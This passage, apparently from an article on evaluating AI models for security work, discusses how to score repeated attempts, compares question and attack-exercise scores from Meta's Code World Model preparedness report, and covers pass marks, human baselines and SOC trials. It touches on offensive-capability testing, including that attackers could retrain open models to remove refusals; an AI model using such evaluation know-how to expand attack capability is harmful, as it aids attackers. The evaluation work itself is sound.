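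Capable models can still be inconsistent. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models from early 2024 to late 2025 and found that accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. They call the results preliminary, and the tests weren't about security.

The evaluator should choose how to count repeated runs based on the job. Meta, for example, counts an attack exercise as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The table assumes that attempts are independent.

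| Success per attempt | At least one of ten succeeds | All ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | almost 0% |
| 70% | almost 100% | 3% |
| 95% | almost 100% | 60% |

One success in ten may be enough for an attacker whom nobody is watching, but a company that lets an agent close alerts needs it to be right nearly every time.

### When a low score gives false comfort

A high question score can lead a company to trust a weak model, which is the more serious mistake when deciding whether to deploy it. For an agency checking a model for dangerous abilities, the more serious mistake is to clear a strong one, which can happen when a clumsy scaffold, a short time limit or a refusal lowers the task score.

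The Nova Premier evaluation is an example of the second problem. Its CTF score is the share of challenges the model solved in a single response, but an attacker would let the model try something, read the error message and try again. The score therefore probably understates what Nova Premier could do in an agent loop.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Code World Model, an open model with 32 billion parameters, with three other open models. Before releasing Code World Model, Meta tested each model on questions from WMDP-Cyber, then on three kinds of attack exercise. The table gives percentages for the questions and two of the exercises.

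| Model | WMDP-Cyber questions | Cybench tasks solved | Hack The Box steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5 | 17.5 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0 | 25.0 | 53.7 |
| Code World Model | 63.6 | 25.0 | 41.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4 | 27.5 | 41.9 |

The question scores rank the models in nearly the opposite order to Cybench, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Their correlation with the Hack The Box steps is 0.8. Four models are too few for either correlation to be very reliable, and the best and worst models are only four tasks apart on Cybench. But an evaluator who had run only one of the exercises could have drawn a confident but wrong conclusion about the value of the questions.

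One possible reason for the difference is that the models had far more help on Hack The Box. Meta told them which kinds of vulnerability were present and which steps to complete. If an agent failed a step, it received the correct result and moved on to the next one. This made Hack The Box more like an exam than Cybench was, since the models had no such guidance on Cybench.

No model took over any of the ten Hack The Box machines. Meta attributes this to the difficulty of keeping track of a long attack and building on earlier steps, but the step results allow a simpler explanation. If a machine has six steps and a model succeeds at each 54 per cent of the time, it completes all six about once in 40 tries, even if it never loses track of the attack.

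Meta gives the details an outsider needs to judge the task scores. The agents had only two tools, Bash and Python, and 15 minutes per attempt. Meta says longer runs brought few more successes, though that might change with better tools. It also acknowledges that the simple scaffold may underestimate the models. Meta didn't retrain the models to remove refusals, as an attacker could with an open model. gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice instead of attacking, which may partly explain why it solved none of the hard Cybench challenges.

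The comparison between models is more reliable than the individual scores because all four models used the same scaffold. Meta concludes that releasing Code World Model adds little to the risk from models that anyone can already download. This argument is reasonable for one release, but the standard gets looser each time a stronger open model comes out. Meta's remark that the results show the limits of "frontier LLMs" goes too far, because AISI had reported a month earlier that Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step network attack.

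### Why the scores should not be averaged

Suppose an evaluator has question, hunting and triage scores for two models.

| Model | Questions | Hunting | Triage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam specialist | 95 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| All-rounder | 60 | 45 | 45 | 50 |

The all-rounder and the exam specialist have the same average, so the average can't help a team choose between them. A team that needs help with triage should prefer the all-rounder, while one that wants a reference tool for analysts might prefer the exam specialist.

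The average also depends on arbitrary features of the tests. If the questions have four options, correcting for blind guessing lowers the 95 to 93.3 and the 60 to 46.7. The averages become 49.4 and 45.6, which moves the exam specialist into the lead even though neither model has changed.

Setting a minimum score for each ability that the job needs avoids this. A minimum of 40 in both hunting and triage would accept the all-rounder and reject the exam specialist. Chona and colleagues set a minimum for each ATT&CK tactic, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell below most of them, which its average of 46 per cent doesn't show.

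Pass marks have their own problems. Somebody has to choose them, and a pass mark of 50 per cent separates a model that scores 49 from one that scores 51, though the two hardly differ. With many pass marks, even a good model is likely to miss one by chance. If it has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of 13 pass marks, and the results are independent, it will meet all of them only 25 per cent of the time. It is therefore better to set a few pass marks based on what the job requires than one for every category in a catalogue.

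Where a mistake would be dangerous, the evaluator can require the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed the pass mark. A model that passed 60 per cent of 26 episodes would fail a pass mark of 50 per cent, because its interval starts at about 41 per cent. The evaluator should also set the pass marks before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to adjust them for a favourite model.

NIST's newer draft on combining several tests, the TEVV-Athlon framework, takes a similar approach (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). An organisation builds an assessment from several test events around its own objectives, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Corporate Compliance Insights warns that passing such an assessment can still create misplaced confidence if the tests didn't measure what the organisation needed to know.

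### People on the same tasks

A human baseline shows whether a score is good for the job. Without one, readers can't tell whether a model that scores 45 per cent on a triage test is failing or outperforming working analysts. The analysts need the same evidence, tools and time as the model, and there should be enough of them that one unusually good or tired person doesn't decide the result.

The tasks should also have answers that don't depend on opinion. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) compared how 50 security professionals and five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rated the same risk scenarios from 0 to 10. The models consistently gave lower ratings, and Pinto and colleagues conclude that they underestimate risk. But the scenarios were hypothetical, so the professionals could instead have overestimated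 it. Tasks with planted attacks avoid this problem because the evaluator knows what happened.

Testing how well a person and a model work together requires a trial with and without the model, not just a comparison between the two. Meta ran such a trial for *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), giving novices and experienced attackers Llama 3 405B as a chat assistant, and found no statistically significant benefit for novices. Llama 3 405B is now old, and a chat assistant can do much less than a current agent.

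A result like this also doesn't rule out a real benefit, because small trials can reliably detect only large effects. With 30 people in two equal groups, a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit of about one standard deviation, enough to lift an average participant to roughly the 85th percentile. With 149 people, it has the same chance of detecting a benefit about half as large.

In an earlier trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot with 149 novice analysts, those with the assistant were 25.9 per cent faster and 7 per cent more accurate, according to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). The survey also notes that Microsoft was testing its own product, that participants knew whether they had the assistant, and that the trial was not peer reviewed.

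*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), another Microsoft study, tested an agent that sorts suspicious e-mails reported by employees. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious e-mails per minute as analysts without it. Part of that gain came from the order of the queue. If the agent puts the most likely attacks at the top, analysts find more of them per minute even if they judge each e-mail no better.

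Bono also reports a 77 per cent improvement in the accuracy of verdicts. If this means that the share of correct verdicts rose by 77 per cent, the control group was right at most 56 per cent of the time and would be easy to beat. Encouragingly, analysts didn't simply accept the agent's verdicts of "malicious", but wrongly accepting a verdict of "harmless" would be a worse mistake.

### Beside the analyst before acting alone

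Trials in a working SOC are more realistic but harder to interpret. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that analysts used in a university's SOC. The analysts chose which cases to bring to it, and a few of them accounted for most of the use. The researchers kept changing the companion during the trial, and they compared its speed with the analysts' estimates of how long the work would have taken by hand. This is a sensible way to develop a tool, but it is weak evidence that the tool saves time, since analysts may have brought it the cases where they expected it to help.

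In the first stage of a stricter trial, the system would decide on every alert, but analysts wouldn't see its decisions until they had made their own. A senior analyst would then examine the disagreements, plus a random sample of the alerts that both the system and the original analyst closed, because both can miss the same attack. In a second stage, the team would randomly choose which alerts come with the system's advice. The team could then measure whether the advice makes analysts faster or more accurate, and whether they stop checking it.

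Even a good trial is slow because real attacks are rare. If a system misses none of *n* attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that it misses fewer than 5 per cent, it would have to catch 60 attacks in a row. If one alert in 1,000 is real, the trial would need about 60,000 alerts.

Staging harmless imitations of attacks on the company's own network is faster, and the team knows when and where each one happened. The imitations need to be as varied as real attacks, since 60 copies of one website scan would test only whether the system recognises that scan. If the results are good enough, the team can let the system close one low-risk type of alert on its own and keep checking a random sample of the alerts it closes.
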